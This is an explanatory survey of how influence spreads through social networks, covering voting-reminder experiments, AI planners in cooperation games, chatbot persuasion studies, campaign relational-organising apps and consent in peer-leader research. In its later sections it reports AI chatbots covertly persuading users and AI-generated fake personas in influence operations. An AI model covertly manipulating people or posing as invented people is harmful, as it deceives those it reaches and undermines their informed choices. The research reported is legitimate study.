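The second row shows the effect of adding contacts' pictures, since the two reminders differed only in the pictures. The estimates suggest that the pictures account for the whole effect, but the interval in the third row is wide enough to include an effect of the plain reminder as large as that of the pictures.

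The pictures raised the share of people who clicked the "I Voted" button from 17.96% to 20.04%, an increase more than five times as large as the change in recorded votes. An estimate of the effect based on clicks alone would therefore have been too high. Two better-known experiments, Facebook's study of emotional contagion and a covert test of AI-written comments on Reddit, measured only what people wrote online.

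Bond and colleagues also compared the friends of people who had received the reminder with the friends of people who had not. They ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on the site, and called the top fifth close. The average user had about 10 close friends and 139 others. Each close friend who received the reminder with faces raised a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points, while other friends had no detectable effect. The researchers estimate that the reminder increased turnout by about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

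The second number is very uncertain. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the reminders among users, 95% of the resulting estimates fell between −0.181 and 0.174, so 0.224 is unlikely to be pure chance. But a margin of that width around 0.224 would mean anywhere from about 60,000 to 500,000 extra voters.

It is also hard to see how the influence could have spread. The reminder made its recipients only 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote. If it affected their close friends only through these extra voters, each extra voter would have had to bring out more than half of their close friends (0.224 ÷ 0.39), even though many of those friends would have voted anyway. Unless the estimate is too high, much of the influence must have come from people who would have voted without the reminder but talked about voting more because of it.

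### The repeat in 2012

Facebook repeated the experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election, this time separating two messages that had been combined in 2010 (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017, *Social influence and political mobilization*). One was a banner, similar to the earlier reminder, that listed up to four friends who had reported voting. The other was a story in the user's feed about a friend who had voted, with no button and no link to a polling place.

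Among 15 million users with matching voting records, turnout was 73.91% in the group assigned to get neither message and 74.08% in the group assigned to get both. The difference of 0.17 points could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raises it to 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44). These figures include people who didn't log in that day, which makes the effect look smaller than it was for those who did. The separate estimates are 0.12 points for the banner and 0.10 for the feed stories, and neither differs clearly from zero.

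Each close friend in the banner group raised a user's chance of voting by 0.10 percentage points. The effect of each close friend in the feed group was 0.01 points, indistinguishable from zero. Jones and colleagues estimate that the messages brought out about 90,000 voters directly and 180,000 through close friends.

The repeat experiment supports the finding that a reminder also affects the recipient's close friends. However, it doesn't retest the effect of friends' faces, because every banner included friends. The feed stories come closest to simply showing people what their contacts do, and their effect was too small to detect. The researchers also narrowed the definition of a close friend from the top fifth of friendships to the top tenth, which could affect the result.

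The two experiments suggest that voting spreads between close friends rather than ordinary Facebook friends. In 2010 users had about 14 ordinary friends for every close one, so an algorithm that gave every tie the same propagation probability would mostly count ties along which voting doesn't seem to spread. Neither experiment shows how to choose seeds, since Facebook sent the reminder to nearly everyone.

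Reminders can also make people aware of an election. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026) describes a test of voting reminders in a simulated version of Facebook. Among 267 people who saw reminders, the number who had heard of an upcoming special election rose from 55 to 131, an increase of 28 percentage points. Among 267 who saw none, it rose from 44 to 50. Such a test can measure awareness and stated intentions, but not whether anyone votes.

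### One contact or several

The choice of seeds depends heavily on whether people need to hear from several contacts. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (Kozitsin and Proskurnikov, 2026) reviews two experiments on this question. Bjarke Mønsted and colleagues used coordinated bots on Twitter and found that complex contagion explained the spread of behaviour better than simple contagion. In a nationwide randomised trial, Lee and colleagues found that people with several active contacts adopted more often than the independent cascade model predicts. For example, if each contact has a 10% chance of success, the model predicts a 19% chance of adoption with two contacts, so a higher rate is a sign of reinforcement.

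Kozitsin and Proskurnikov studied likes on VKontakte, a Russian social network. They followed 308 local news posts among about 293,000 users in the Tomsk region of Siberia. Users with one friend who had liked a post were about four times as likely to like it as users with none. Likes by friends of friends also predicted whether a user would like a post, even when none of the user's friends had liked it.

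The best single predictor came from counting, for each of a user's friends, how many of that friend's friends had liked the post, and taking the largest count. In the nine-person network, a like from Ana would raise Ben's count from 0 to 1, even though the two are not directly connected and their shared friends may not have reacted.

Despite the title, this is weak evidence of influence, because users were not randomly assigned to see particular likes. Friends of friends may like the same posts because they live in the same district and care about the same local news. VKontakte's ranking software may also show popular posts to everyone, whoever liked them. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov could not see what appeared in anyone's feed, and they acknowledge that they can't separate popularity from indirect exposure. If the feed explains the result, the platform itself connects people like Ana and Ben,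 and a map of friendships would not show that connection.

They also report that, after allowing for other factors, people with more friends who had liked a post were less likely to like it. This surprising result may not be real, because the analysis also included the number of separate circles these friends came from. The two numbers are almost the same for most users, so their effects are hard to separate.

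### Comments from strangers

Platforms also expose people to influence from strangers. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) tested this with posts for Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. They first advertised the posts to about 135,000 Facebook users and collected the comments, which did not represent the audience well. In conservative areas, the number of approving reactions, such as likes, was about 7% of the number of people reached, while the figure for approving comments was only about 0.3%. About three quarters of all comments there were conservative.

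Donati and Song then showed one post about environmental justice to roughly a million other users. Facebook's testing tool randomly assigned each user to see the post with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Software immediately hid every new comment so that participants couldn't influence one another.

Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks on the link by 15%, compared with no comments. Supportive comments had little effect. The percentages are large partly because only about 2 users in 10,000 reacted to, commented on or shared an advertisement, so a 43% increase amounts to less than one extra response per 10,000 users. Facebook also hides comments until the user opens them, and only about 3 users in 1,000 did.

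In a separate survey experiment with the same kinds of comments, people who saw opposing comments spent longer looking at the posts. But their attitudes became less progressive, and they gave 7.2% less to the organisation than people who saw no comments. Software that maximised clicks would therefore prioritise the comments that most harmed the cause.

The experiment can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of conservative views, because every post was progressive. It also can't show what happens when readers see and answer one another, since the researchers deliberately prevented this. The commenters were strangers, so it doesn't show whether the same words from a friend would have had more effect.

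### Bots that help a group to coordinate

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) placed simple programs, or bots, in networks of people. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 games. Each game had 20 positions, and each player chose green, orange or purple. Players could see only their direct neighbours' colours, and the group succeeded once no two neighbours had the same colour. The group had five minutes, and everyone earned more if it finished sooner.

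Such games can get stuck. For example, four people in a row with only two colours might choose green, orange, orange and green. The two in the middle clash, but if either switches, they clash with their other neighbour instead. Alternating colours would solve the problem, but nobody can improve matters alone, so someone has to make a move that doesn't help at the time.

In most games the researchers replaced three people with bots. The bots picked whichever colour caused the fewest clashes, except that in some games they chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. They took the best-connected positions, the least connected ones or random ones. Bots in the best-connected positions that chose at random 10% of the time were the only one of these nine combinations that clearly helped. With them, 17 of 20 groups finished in time, compared with 20 of 30 groups without bots, and the median time fell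 from 232 seconds to 103. These bots also changed how people played with one another, which resolved clashes between players who had no tie to a bot.

With nine combinations, at least one result this strong (p = 0.015) would turn up by chance about 13% of the time. But a single test of whether all the conditions were the same also gave a low p-value (0.024), which makes chance a less likely explanation. In a further experiment with 340 people, the bots worked about as well when players knew which neighbours were bots.

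The game was an easy case in one respect, because all the players already wanted the same outcome and the bots didn't have to persuade anyone. Someone promoting condoms, by contrast, may have to persuade people who don't want to use them.

### Choosing who is tied to whom

Cooperation is harder, because players can gain by letting others pay. In a common version of the game, a player who cooperates pays 5 cents for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives 10 cents. A player who defects pays nothing. A player whose four neighbours all cooperate earns 20 cents by cooperating and 40 by defecting. As a result, cooperation usually declines over time.

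Software can influence a group's behaviour by suggesting which ties to make or break. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, gave each of 16 players a bot as an extra neighbour. The bots always cooperated and offered players a chance to change their ties. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, instead trained a single AI planner that had access to the whole network and advised everyone.

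The planner learned in three steps:

1. The researchers recorded how people played without it and built simulated players to match. Each had a more or less cooperative disposition. Its chance of cooperating also depended on how many neighbours it had and how many of them cooperated. Its chance of accepting a suggestion depended on whether the suggestion was to make or break a tie, and on whether the other player had just cooperated.
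2. The planner, a neural network, took in all the ties and everyone's latest choices, and produced a probability for each possible suggestion. It started at random and played many games with simulated players. Its reward depended on the players' money and the quality of the suggestions. It also learned to predict this reward, and training made suggestions that turned out better than predicted more likely.
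3. The researchers trained 30 copies for up to 50 million simulated rounds each, then tested one of the best on real people, who were free to reject its suggestions.

The table compares the two experiments. The bots' games lasted 30 rounds and the planner's lasted 15.

| Experiment | What the software suggested | Players cooperating at the start | Players cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
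| Bots | No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| | Random ties to make or break | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| | New ties to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| | Breaking ties to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |
| Planner | Nothing | 69.5% (average of all groups) | 42.8% |
| | Random changes | | 57.0% |
| | Keeping cooperators together and defectors apart | | 61.2% |
| | The trained planner's suggestions | | 77.7% |

The trained planner nearly always suggested ties between cooperators and always suggested breaking ties between defectors. Early in the game it often suggested ties between defectors and cooperators, and later it more often suggested breaking them. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated. Defectors still earned more than cooperators on average, so money alone can't explain why so many players cooperated.

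The results of the two experiments seem to conflict. The planner succeeded partly by introducing defectors to cooperators, but cooperation collapsed when the bots did the same. One likely reason is that the bots only offered new ties and never a way out of bad ones, so defectors gained more people to exploit. The planner also limited how many neighbours a defector had.

The disagreement about separating defectors is harder to explain. McKee and colleagues based one of their simpler rules on the bots' most successful approach and tested it in a very similar version of the game, but cooperation fell. This may be because the bots were themselves cooperative neighbours and the games with bots were twice as long. Chance may also have contributed, since one experiment had only 8 groups per rule and the other had 11 to 13.

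McKee and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule could replace the neural network once the network had found its strategy. The rule depended only on the round and on who had cooperated. For example, its chance of suggesting that a cooperator and a defector break their tie rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule worked about as well as the trained planner. Two other planners that gave people many ties, regardless of who cooperated, made cooperation fall.

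Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) later found something similar in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. They trained an AI planner to share out resources in a game where players could give some back or keep everything. The planner learned to be more generous when resources were plentiful and to give defectors less for a while. The researchers then used its behaviour to derive a rule that people could understand, which performed about as well and was more popular with players. In these games, AI was most useful for discovering a good rule, which people could then apply without AI.

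Bots can also help with creative work, according to *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (2024). But the bots gave people extra connections, which may explain part of the gain. Bots that link similar people could also narrow the range of views those people see.

All these networks existed only for a game. McKee and colleagues' players were strangers who spent about 27 minutes on the study and earned $11.79 on average. Breaking a tie to an anonymous player has no consequences outside the game, whereas a young person at a drop-in centre may depend on a friend for a place to sleep. The experiments also ended too soon to show whether people would behave differently afterwards.

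### Language models as stand-ins for people

A planner trained on simulated people can learn only what the simulation gets right. Language models make it easy to simulate players without first fitting a model of their choices. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares such agents with people in an earlier cooperation experiment. A version of Llama 4, Meta's open model, reproduced the early fall and later levelling off of cooperation across the group. But the agents didn't vary in the same way as people. People also responded to their neighbours differently depending on whether they themselves had just cooperated or defected, and the agents didn't reproduce this pattern.

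This is a serious problem for choosing seeds, because an organiser needs to know how particular people will act. A simulation can predict the group average correctly and still be wrong about every individual.

So far, few experiments seem to have placed language models in live networks of people. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti et al., 2026) mentions one related field experiment, which used Reddit's awards to compare how susceptible people are to influence from artificial agents and from other people. The evidence on what language models can do in a conversation with one person is much stronger.

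### Talking to people directly

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI influenced people's behaviour as well as their stated beliefs.

Being open about the intent to persuade seems to help persuasion, or at least not to hinder it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A 1-point shift is still equivalent to 100,000 people in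 a population of ten million.

These 21 points and the 0.39 points from the Facebook reminder measure different things, so they don't show that conversation is about 50 times as effective. The 21 points are a change in opinion after a whole conversation, while the 0.39 points are a change in recorded votes after a glance at a web page. Someone can change their mind about a policy without doing anything, and many people in 2010 would have voted with or without a reminder.

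Contacts could add to direct persuasion in at least two ways. They can make a message more convincing, as friends' faces seem to have done in 2010, although the evidence for this is one comparison with a wide margin of error. They can also spread the effect to other people. In 2012, for each person the messages brought out to vote, about two more people voted among close friends. If the same held for an AI conversation that changed the behaviour of 2 people in 100, 100 conversations would change the behaviour of 6 people, 2 directly and 4 among close friends.

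But an organiser could also change 6 people by holding 300 conversations and ignoring the network. A conversation with software costs far less than training a peer leader, so it may be cheaper to talk to everyone than to find out who knows whom. Influence maximisation is valuable mainly when an organiser can reach only a few people directly.

Direct conversation with a chatbot reaches only people who are willing to talk to one. It also can't show someone that their friends have changed, which peer-led programmes rely on. For a complex contagion such as condom use, the effect of a persuasive argument might fade quickly if nobody else in the group behaves differently, but none of these experiments tests this.

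A direct test would randomly assign one, both or neither of the friends in each pair to have an open conversation with an AI system, then track both friends' behaviour for several months, using records where possible. This would show how much a conversation changes the person who has it, how much it changes their friend, and whether the combined effect of two conversations is greater than the sum of their separate effects. No such experiment appears to have been published.

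A large platform could easily run an experiment on AI-chosen peer leaders. However, Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that platforms usually don't disclose their experiments, and that outsiders can't repeat them. Companies work with academics only occasionally and choose whom to work with. Condom-Tibau and colleagues instead propose experiments on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds and moderation tools and test them on the network's daily users.

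## Deployed systems that reach people through their contacts

Campaigns, companies and covert propagandists already use software to reach people through others they know or think they know. Public accounts of these systems can show that a practice exists and sometimes how many people it involves, but seldom whether it works. Testing that requires comparing the people reached with similar people who weren't, and few operators publish such a comparison. Many of the figures also come from people who built, sell or invested in the tools.

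### Telling supporters which friends to contact

In 2012 Barack Obama's re-election campaign had trouble reaching voters under 30. It lacked phone numbers for most of them. It did have 25 million fans on Facebook, but the city with the most of them was Jakarta. The campaign's answer was Targeted Sharing, a Facebook tool that gave each supporter a list of friends to contact. Rayid Ghani, in *What can non-profits learn from social media targeting*, gives a first-hand account of how it worked:

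1. A supporter authorised the campaign's app, which collected their list of friends and data about those friends.
2. Predictive models estimated which friends would respond if this particular supporter asked them. The campaign ran them separately for persuasion, volunteering, registration and turnout.
3. The campaign matched supporters with the people it wanted to reach, and showed each supporter a few names with something to share.

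Over a million supporters authorised the app in three months, which gave the campaign potential access to more than 200 million people. The campaign tried to match these people to public voting records, and in its last days it emailed supporters the names and photos of friends in swing states. ProPublica's *Everything We Know So Far About Obama's Big Data Operation* describes the matching as far from perfect. An official from the opposing Romney campaign, who had joined the mailing list, was asked to contact his friend Eric Cantor, the Republican majority leader in the House.

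The campaign faced an easier problem than the Los Angeles team. Its supporters had already volunteered, so it didn't have to pick a few seeds, and it tried to reach only their direct contacts. If no two supporters had a friend in common, software could take the most promising names from each supporter's list. Shared friends complicate this, because a second request may be wasted or may be the extra encouragement someone needs. Ghani does not explain how the campaign handled shared friends.

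Ghani reports that half of the supporters who saw suggestions shared something with an average of 10 to 15 friends, and that 15% of those friends clicked. At those rates, 100 supporters who saw suggestions would produce about 75 to 113 clicks. People clicked five times as often when the model had predicted that the sender would influence them as when the suggestion was random. By the time he published these figures, Ghani was turning the tool into a product for charities.

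Clicks are also a poor measure of influence, as Facebook's 2010 voting reminder showed. Suppose a supporter has two friends. One votes in every election and clicks on most of what the supporter sends. The other ignores links and votes half the time, but would vote 60% of the time if the supporter asked. Asking the first friend produces more clicks but no extra votes, while asking the second adds a tenth of a vote on average.

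The campaign ran better tests of its phone calls. According to ProPublica, callers asked voters to rate their support for Obama, discussed a policy issue with them and then asked again. Analysts used these experiments to predict which voters could be persuaded. One official said the effect of a call lasted about three weeks. No published experiment appears to measure the effect of Targeted Sharing on votes.

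### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known case of collecting data on people's friends began in 2014, when Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. The case involved no messages between friends. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data on their users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's later estimate. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

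Two Republican analysts said that the Obama campaign had used the same Facebook interface, according to the Benton Institute's *Obama Campaign's "Targeted Share" App Also Used Facebook Data*. The interface gave the campaign data on people who had never contacted it. *Why Obama Likes Facebook*, also from the Benton Institute, reports that when 150,000 people had installed the campaign's app, the campaign could already see the birth dates, locations and likes of many of their friends.

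The fact-checking site PolitiFact compares the Obama campaign's use of friends' data with Cambridge Analytica's. The friends did not consent in either case, but Obama's supporters knew they were giving data to a political campaign, while the people who took the quiz used by Cambridge Analytica believed it was for academic research. The Obama campaign also needed its supporters to pass the message on, and any of them could refuse, whereas Cambridge Analytica sent advertisements directly to the quiz-takers, their friends and people who resembled them.

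The evidence that the targeting worked is weak. PolitiFact cites research by the political scientist Eitan Hersh, who found that neither campaign's tactic was very effective at persuading people to vote. The UK's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica and its parent company had mostly used widely available methods, and that some of their own staff doubted the accuracy of the results. The case still shows how much data a few consenting people can give away about others.

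### From Facebook to the address book

In 2014 Facebook began to close off data on users' friends. Teddy Goff, who had run Obama's digital campaign, said that this would make targeted sharing impossible, according to Political Wire's *Facebook App That Helped Obama Win Is Shutdown* (2014). Campaigns turned to the address books on supporters' phones. Asking supporters to start with people they already know is called relational organising, which ActBlue's *Relational Organizing 101* explains for campaign staff.

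By the 2020 election, an app called Team was searching volunteers' phones for people Democratic campaigns wanted to reach (Texas Public Radio, 2020). Joe Biden's campaign used a similar app, Reach, in 2024. The app compared volunteers' contacts with a Democratic database that included people's voting history, and supplied messages that volunteers could personalise and text to their friends.

Michigan Public's *It's easy to tune out politics* (2024) describes a house party in Wisconsin where volunteers installed the Reach app. Some hesitated to give the app their address books. Several had each other's numbers and ended up sending campaign messages to one another. The popularity pilot in Los Angeles had a similar problem, because its leaders had many ties to one another.

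Elliott Echols, a former political director of the Republican National Committee, warned that volunteers would mostly write to friends who already agreed with them. This is likely, because people tend to befriend those who are like them (homophily). However, Ben Wikler, who chaired the Democratic Party in Wisconsin, said that more than half of the voters whom volunteers contacted through Reach were not on the party's list. Both could be right, because a voter can be missing from the list and still agree with the friend who writes to them.

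Republican campaigns have such tools too. Numinar's *Voter Data Platform* advertises an app that matches a supporter's contacts to the voter file and shows which friends still need to register or return a ballot. In *How to use Relational to contact your friends*, Ray tells users to select a contact, then review and personalise the text. The list of friends who haven't voted is useful, but it comes from official records and doesn't require predicting who influences whom. Numinar also advertises that a reminder from an acquaintance is ten times as effective as one from a stranger, but buyers should treat that figure as marketing.

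In 2025, Apple's new iPhone software moved texts from unknown numbers into a separate folder, which gave campaigns another reason to work through friends. Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigners See Relational Organizing as Workaround for iOS 26* reports that consultants recommended messages from friends as a way around the filter. Numinar's founder, Will Long, admitted that these messages were harder to scale up than mass texting.

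The Democratic National Committee (DNC) had the same difficulty. According to its report *Organizing to Win in 2026* (2026), the DNC trained more than 500 supporters in 2025 to talk to people they knew, largely without the usual relational apps. They held over 6,000 conversations, or about 12 each. This is close to the 14 that each leader agreed to hold in Jeffrey Kelly's first HIV programme. DNC volunteers also made over a million ordinary phone calls that year, more than 160 for every conversation with an acquaintance.

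A company called Relentless reached more people. It has matched a social graph, a record of who knows whom, to the voter file. In Pennsylvania's 2025 judicial elections it worked with the group For Our Future on what Higher Ground Labs' *The Impact of HGL’s Portfolio in the 2025 Elections* (2025) calls the first "outside-in" relational programme. The name suggests that organisers started with the voters they wanted and looked for people who knew them, which would be closer to choosing seeds than what earlier apps did. The programme produced 40,000 conversations with targeted voters and more than 22,600 plans to vote. Higher Ground Labs, which invests in Relentless, doesn't say how the software made its choices or how many of these people would have voted anyway.

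The favourable election results can't settle that. Other companies in the same portfolio also worked on the Pennsylvania race, so its outcome isn't evidence for any one of them. Higher Ground Labs reports that 62% of the people reached through another of its companies, SoSha, were Republicans or independents. This doesn't answer Echols's concern, because those two groups make up well over half of American adults, and an audience picked at random would look much the same.

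### AI in the 2026 midterms

A year before the 2026 elections, Schneier on Security's *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* (2025) predicted a more powerful version of these apps. An AI assistant could read a supporter's correspondence with each friend in their address book and draft that friend a political message mentioning shared experiences and past discussions.

Campaigns have so far described more modest uses. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes one relational platform that used AI during California's primary to translate posts and adapt them for each social network. A supporter could turn a campaign's English text into a personal message in Spanish or Hindi and send it to a single friend on WhatsApp. This makes relational organising possible in more languages, but the account does not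 mention any AI that selects the friend.

In much of the other reported use, AI messages voters directly rather than through their friends. Companies train chatbots to sound like a candidate and text with thousands of voters at once. The bots also record what each voter wants, which campaigns use to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, adopted a texting chatbot. Parsi describes himself as largely opposed to AI and said the decision was probably his campaign's most complicated.

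These campaigns have chosen the cheaper method. But a chatbot's texts also come from an unknown number, so Apple's filter may hide them, and a friend's message is still more likely to be seen.

### Suggested ties and paid influencers

Social media companies constantly use network data to suggest new connections. *WTF: The Who to Follow Service at Twitter* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues, 2013) describes how Twitter did it. The software took random paths through the network, starting from a user, to find about 500 accounts close to them. It then ranked the accounts that those 500 followed. Twitter judged the suggestions by how often users accepted them and whether users later engaged with the accounts they had followed.

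A company that suggests connections to its users changes who can influence whom, much as the AI planner did in the cooperation games. The effects can be large. When LinkedIn randomly varied its suggestions among more than 20 million members, suggesting weaker ties led to more job changes, up to a point. But neither Twitter nor LinkedIn was choosing seeds to spread a particular behaviour.

Invitations come closer to using people as messengers. To grow, LinkedIn let members import their email contacts and invite them to connect. If a contact didn't respond, it sent up to two reminders that appeared to come from the member. Some members did not know about the reminders, and some sued. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that they had agreed to the first email, but allowed their claim over the reminders to go ahead. LinkedIn settled for $13 million the following year.

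Advertisers and campaigns also pay people who already have an audience. In May 2026 LAist reported on an influencer whose accounts had posted 34 times in ten days to support Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, or to criticise his main Democratic rival. In the first video she presented her support as a change of heart and did not say that the campaign was paying her. Viewers who thought she was an independent supporter could not discount her message as advertising.

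Influencer marketing is the nearest commercial equivalent of choosing popular leaders, and companies sell software that ranks candidates by audience. There appears to be no public account of a campaign that compared a set of influencers chosen by influence maximisation with a set chosen in a simpler way.

### Assistants with access to a friend

In November 2025 OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT, where several people can talk with one another and the assistant. The assistant replies or stays silent depending on the conversation. It could affect how friends make a decision together, for example by supporting one person's suggestion. But it joins a group that people have already formed, and OpenAI has not said that it aims to steer the group towards a particular behaviour.

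In May 2026 OpenAI added a feature that can message a user's contact. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name one adult, who has to accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason, without any of the chat, and encourages them to check in. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

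The human review matters because serious cases are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million enrolled users are in danger in a given week, and that the software detects 90 of them but also flags one in a thousand of the others. Without the review, friends would receive false alarms about roughly 1,000 people, 11 for every person correctly flagged.

Trusted Contact relies on a friend's influence, but the user, not the software, chooses the friend in advance, and the friend agrees. OpenAI has good reasons to expect contact with a friend to help, since social connection protects against suicide, but the announcement has no results on whether the alerts help. Some users may also say less to ChatGPT if they know that their messages could trigger an alert.

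### Invented friends

Covert influence operations can invent people instead of recruiting real ones. In July 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that it had disrupted a Russian operation that used AI software to create fictitious people on X, many of them posing as Americans. Investigators searched 968 accounts. Readers can mistake such an account for a member of their community, and a group of them can make an opinion seem more common than it is. Peer-led programmes also try to change what people see as normal, but they use real people who hold the views they express.

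Other operations may select their targets more carefully. In August 2025 *The New York Times* reported on documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, which researchers at Vanderbilt University had examined. The documents describe software that collects data on people and online debates and produces content to influence them. GoLaxy had also compiled information on at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied that it had built a bot network or a psychological profiling tool. The documents are much stronger evidence of what GoLaxy was developing or offering than of any effect on people's opinions.

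Reach is easier to observe than persuasion, and it has often been small. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models, and found no sign that this had meaningfully enlarged their audiences. The record leaves out operations that nobody has detected. The models available to such operations have also improved a great deal since 2024, so small audiences then are weak evidence of what they can achieve now.

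### Set against the Los Angeles programme

The table compares these systems with the programme in which CHANGE picked the leaders. The intermediary is the real or invented person between the organiser and the target.

| System | Who picks the intermediary | Network data | What it maximises | Speed of feedback | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles programme | Software | Interviews with about a fifth of the group | Expected number of people informed | Attendance after each session, behaviour after one and three months | Leaders know their role, other participants know they are in a study |
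| Targeted Sharing, 2012 | Supporters volunteer, software matches them with friends | Facebook friends and their profiles | Predicted response to a friend's request | Shares and clicks, almost at once | Supporters know, friends don't know that a model picked them |
| Address-book apps | Volunteers put themselves forward | Phone contacts matched to voter records | Usually conversations with voters the campaign wants | Replies within days, votes after the election | Volunteers know, friends may not know about the matching |
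| Follow suggestions | Software proposes, the user decides | Who follows whom | Accepted suggestions and later activity | Almost at once | Users see the suggestion but not the reasons for it |
| Paid influencers | The campaign or an agency | Mostly audience size and type | Views, reactions or sales | Within hours | Influencers know, viewers only if someone discloses the payment |
| Trusted Contact | The user | One person, named in advance | Nothing, a possible danger triggers an alert | Review within about an hour | Both have agreed |
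| Covert personas | The operator invents them | Public profiles and posts | Attention or a change in opinion | Within hours | The target doesn't know |

The systems with the fastest feedback mostly learn from clicks, replies and views. CHANGE received only a few updates in three weeks, and these recorded who had come to training. A platform can collect thousands of responses in an afternoon and adjust its choices the same day, so it can become very good at increasing whatever it measures. If it measures clicks, it may learn to pick a friend who always clicks over one who might change their mind.

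As early as 2012, Targeted Sharing used machine learning to choose among a supporter's friends. But there is no public evidence that any current AI assistant searches a user's contacts for those who could best change other people's behaviour and learns from the results. There is also no public evidence of a deployed system, apart from the Los Angeles team's, that solves the full problem of choosing a set of people from whom a behaviour will spread.

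This absence is only moderately reassuring. The public learned about Targeted Sharing largely because its builders were proud of it, about LinkedIn's reminders through a lawsuit, and about GoLaxy through leaked documents. A list of suggested friends looks the same from outside whether the software ranked them by closeness or by their power to persuade. An investigator would need the company's records of what it trained the software to maximise to tell the difference.

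## Consent of leaders, their contacts and people who are only named

People who answer a survey about their friends disclose information about those friends, and peer leaders agree to try to change their friends' behaviour. The Los Angeles trial therefore raises questions of consent for others as well as for the 713 young people who enrolled.

### What each group agreed to

All participants gave informed consent before the first survey, under procedures a university review board had approved. Interviewers asked for friends' names only after that. According to Rice and colleagues, staff explained that the names would go into the algorithm that selected the leaders. Participants could be as young as 16, but neither of the team's 2020 reports describes special arrangements for minors.

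Leaders had already consented as participants when they were invited to the training, and neither report describes a separate consent for the role of leader. They could refuse by not attending, which is easy for someone who doesn't want to argue with staff. But organisers then can't tell whether an absent person refused or was unable to come.

The other participants had agreed to the surveys and knew that some people at the centre might become leaders. They had not agreed to any particular conversation, and the reports don't state whether anyone told them who the leaders were. Leaders may also have talked to people who had not agreed to anything. The team encouraged leaders to use social media too, where their messages could reach friends who had never enrolled.

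Finally, participants named some young people who were not in the study. Two research assistants checked which of the named friends had enrolled, and the team discarded the other names. The team therefore held these names only briefly, but even a name on such a list reveals that someone uses a centre for homeless youth. Discarding names also removes from the network map anyone who links two circles of friends but declines to join the study, although that person can still carry news between them.

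### Explaining what the names are for

Wilder and colleagues noticed that young people were much more willing to talk about their contacts when researchers volunteered that a computer program would use the information to pick leaders. This is encouraging, because mentioning an algorithm could easily have put off a group that is warier of authority than most.

The evidence is weak, however. Wilder and colleagues don't report how many people heard the explanation or how many friends those people named, and they don't describe assigning the explanation at random. If staff explained more as the project went on, any increase in names may have come from their becoming better interviewers or better known at the centres. The social workers on the team had offered services there for ten years, so a team of strangers might get a different response. It's also unclear whether mentioning a computer made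 a difference or whether giving any reason would have had the same effect. A simple experiment could test whether the explanation matters by giving it to a random half of interviewees and comparing how many names each half provides.

A longer list of names isn't always more accurate. A participant who knows that the list affects who gets a paid role might add a friend who needs the money. But participants still need an explanation of how the list will be used, whether it leads them to give more names or fewer, because they can't sensibly decide whether to name a friend unless they know what could happen to that friend.

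### People who appear only as names

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules for research on people, defines a research subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains data by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains identifiable private information. Someone who is just named by a friend has had no contact with the investigator, so they count as a subject only if the information about them is private.

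*Ethical Issues in HIV-related Social Network Research Involving Substance-Using Sexual Minorities* calls people who are only named "secondary subjects". It discusses a cautious approach in which researchers presume that everyone named is a subject and ask the review board to waive the requirement for their consent. The board can do so if the risk is no greater than in daily life, the research needs both the waiver and identifiable information to be practicable, and the waiver does not harm the rights or welfare of the people named. Many boards agree to this.

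The *Protocol* for the Sixhumene cohort study, which maps friendships and sexual health among young people in rural South Africa, treats respondents' answers about their social contacts as their own view of their relationships, which they are entitled to share. It still sets conditions for collecting names. Another South African *Protocol*, for a study of people who care for relatives with dementia, lists all three conditions: no other method is available, the researchers protect the names as well as they can, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

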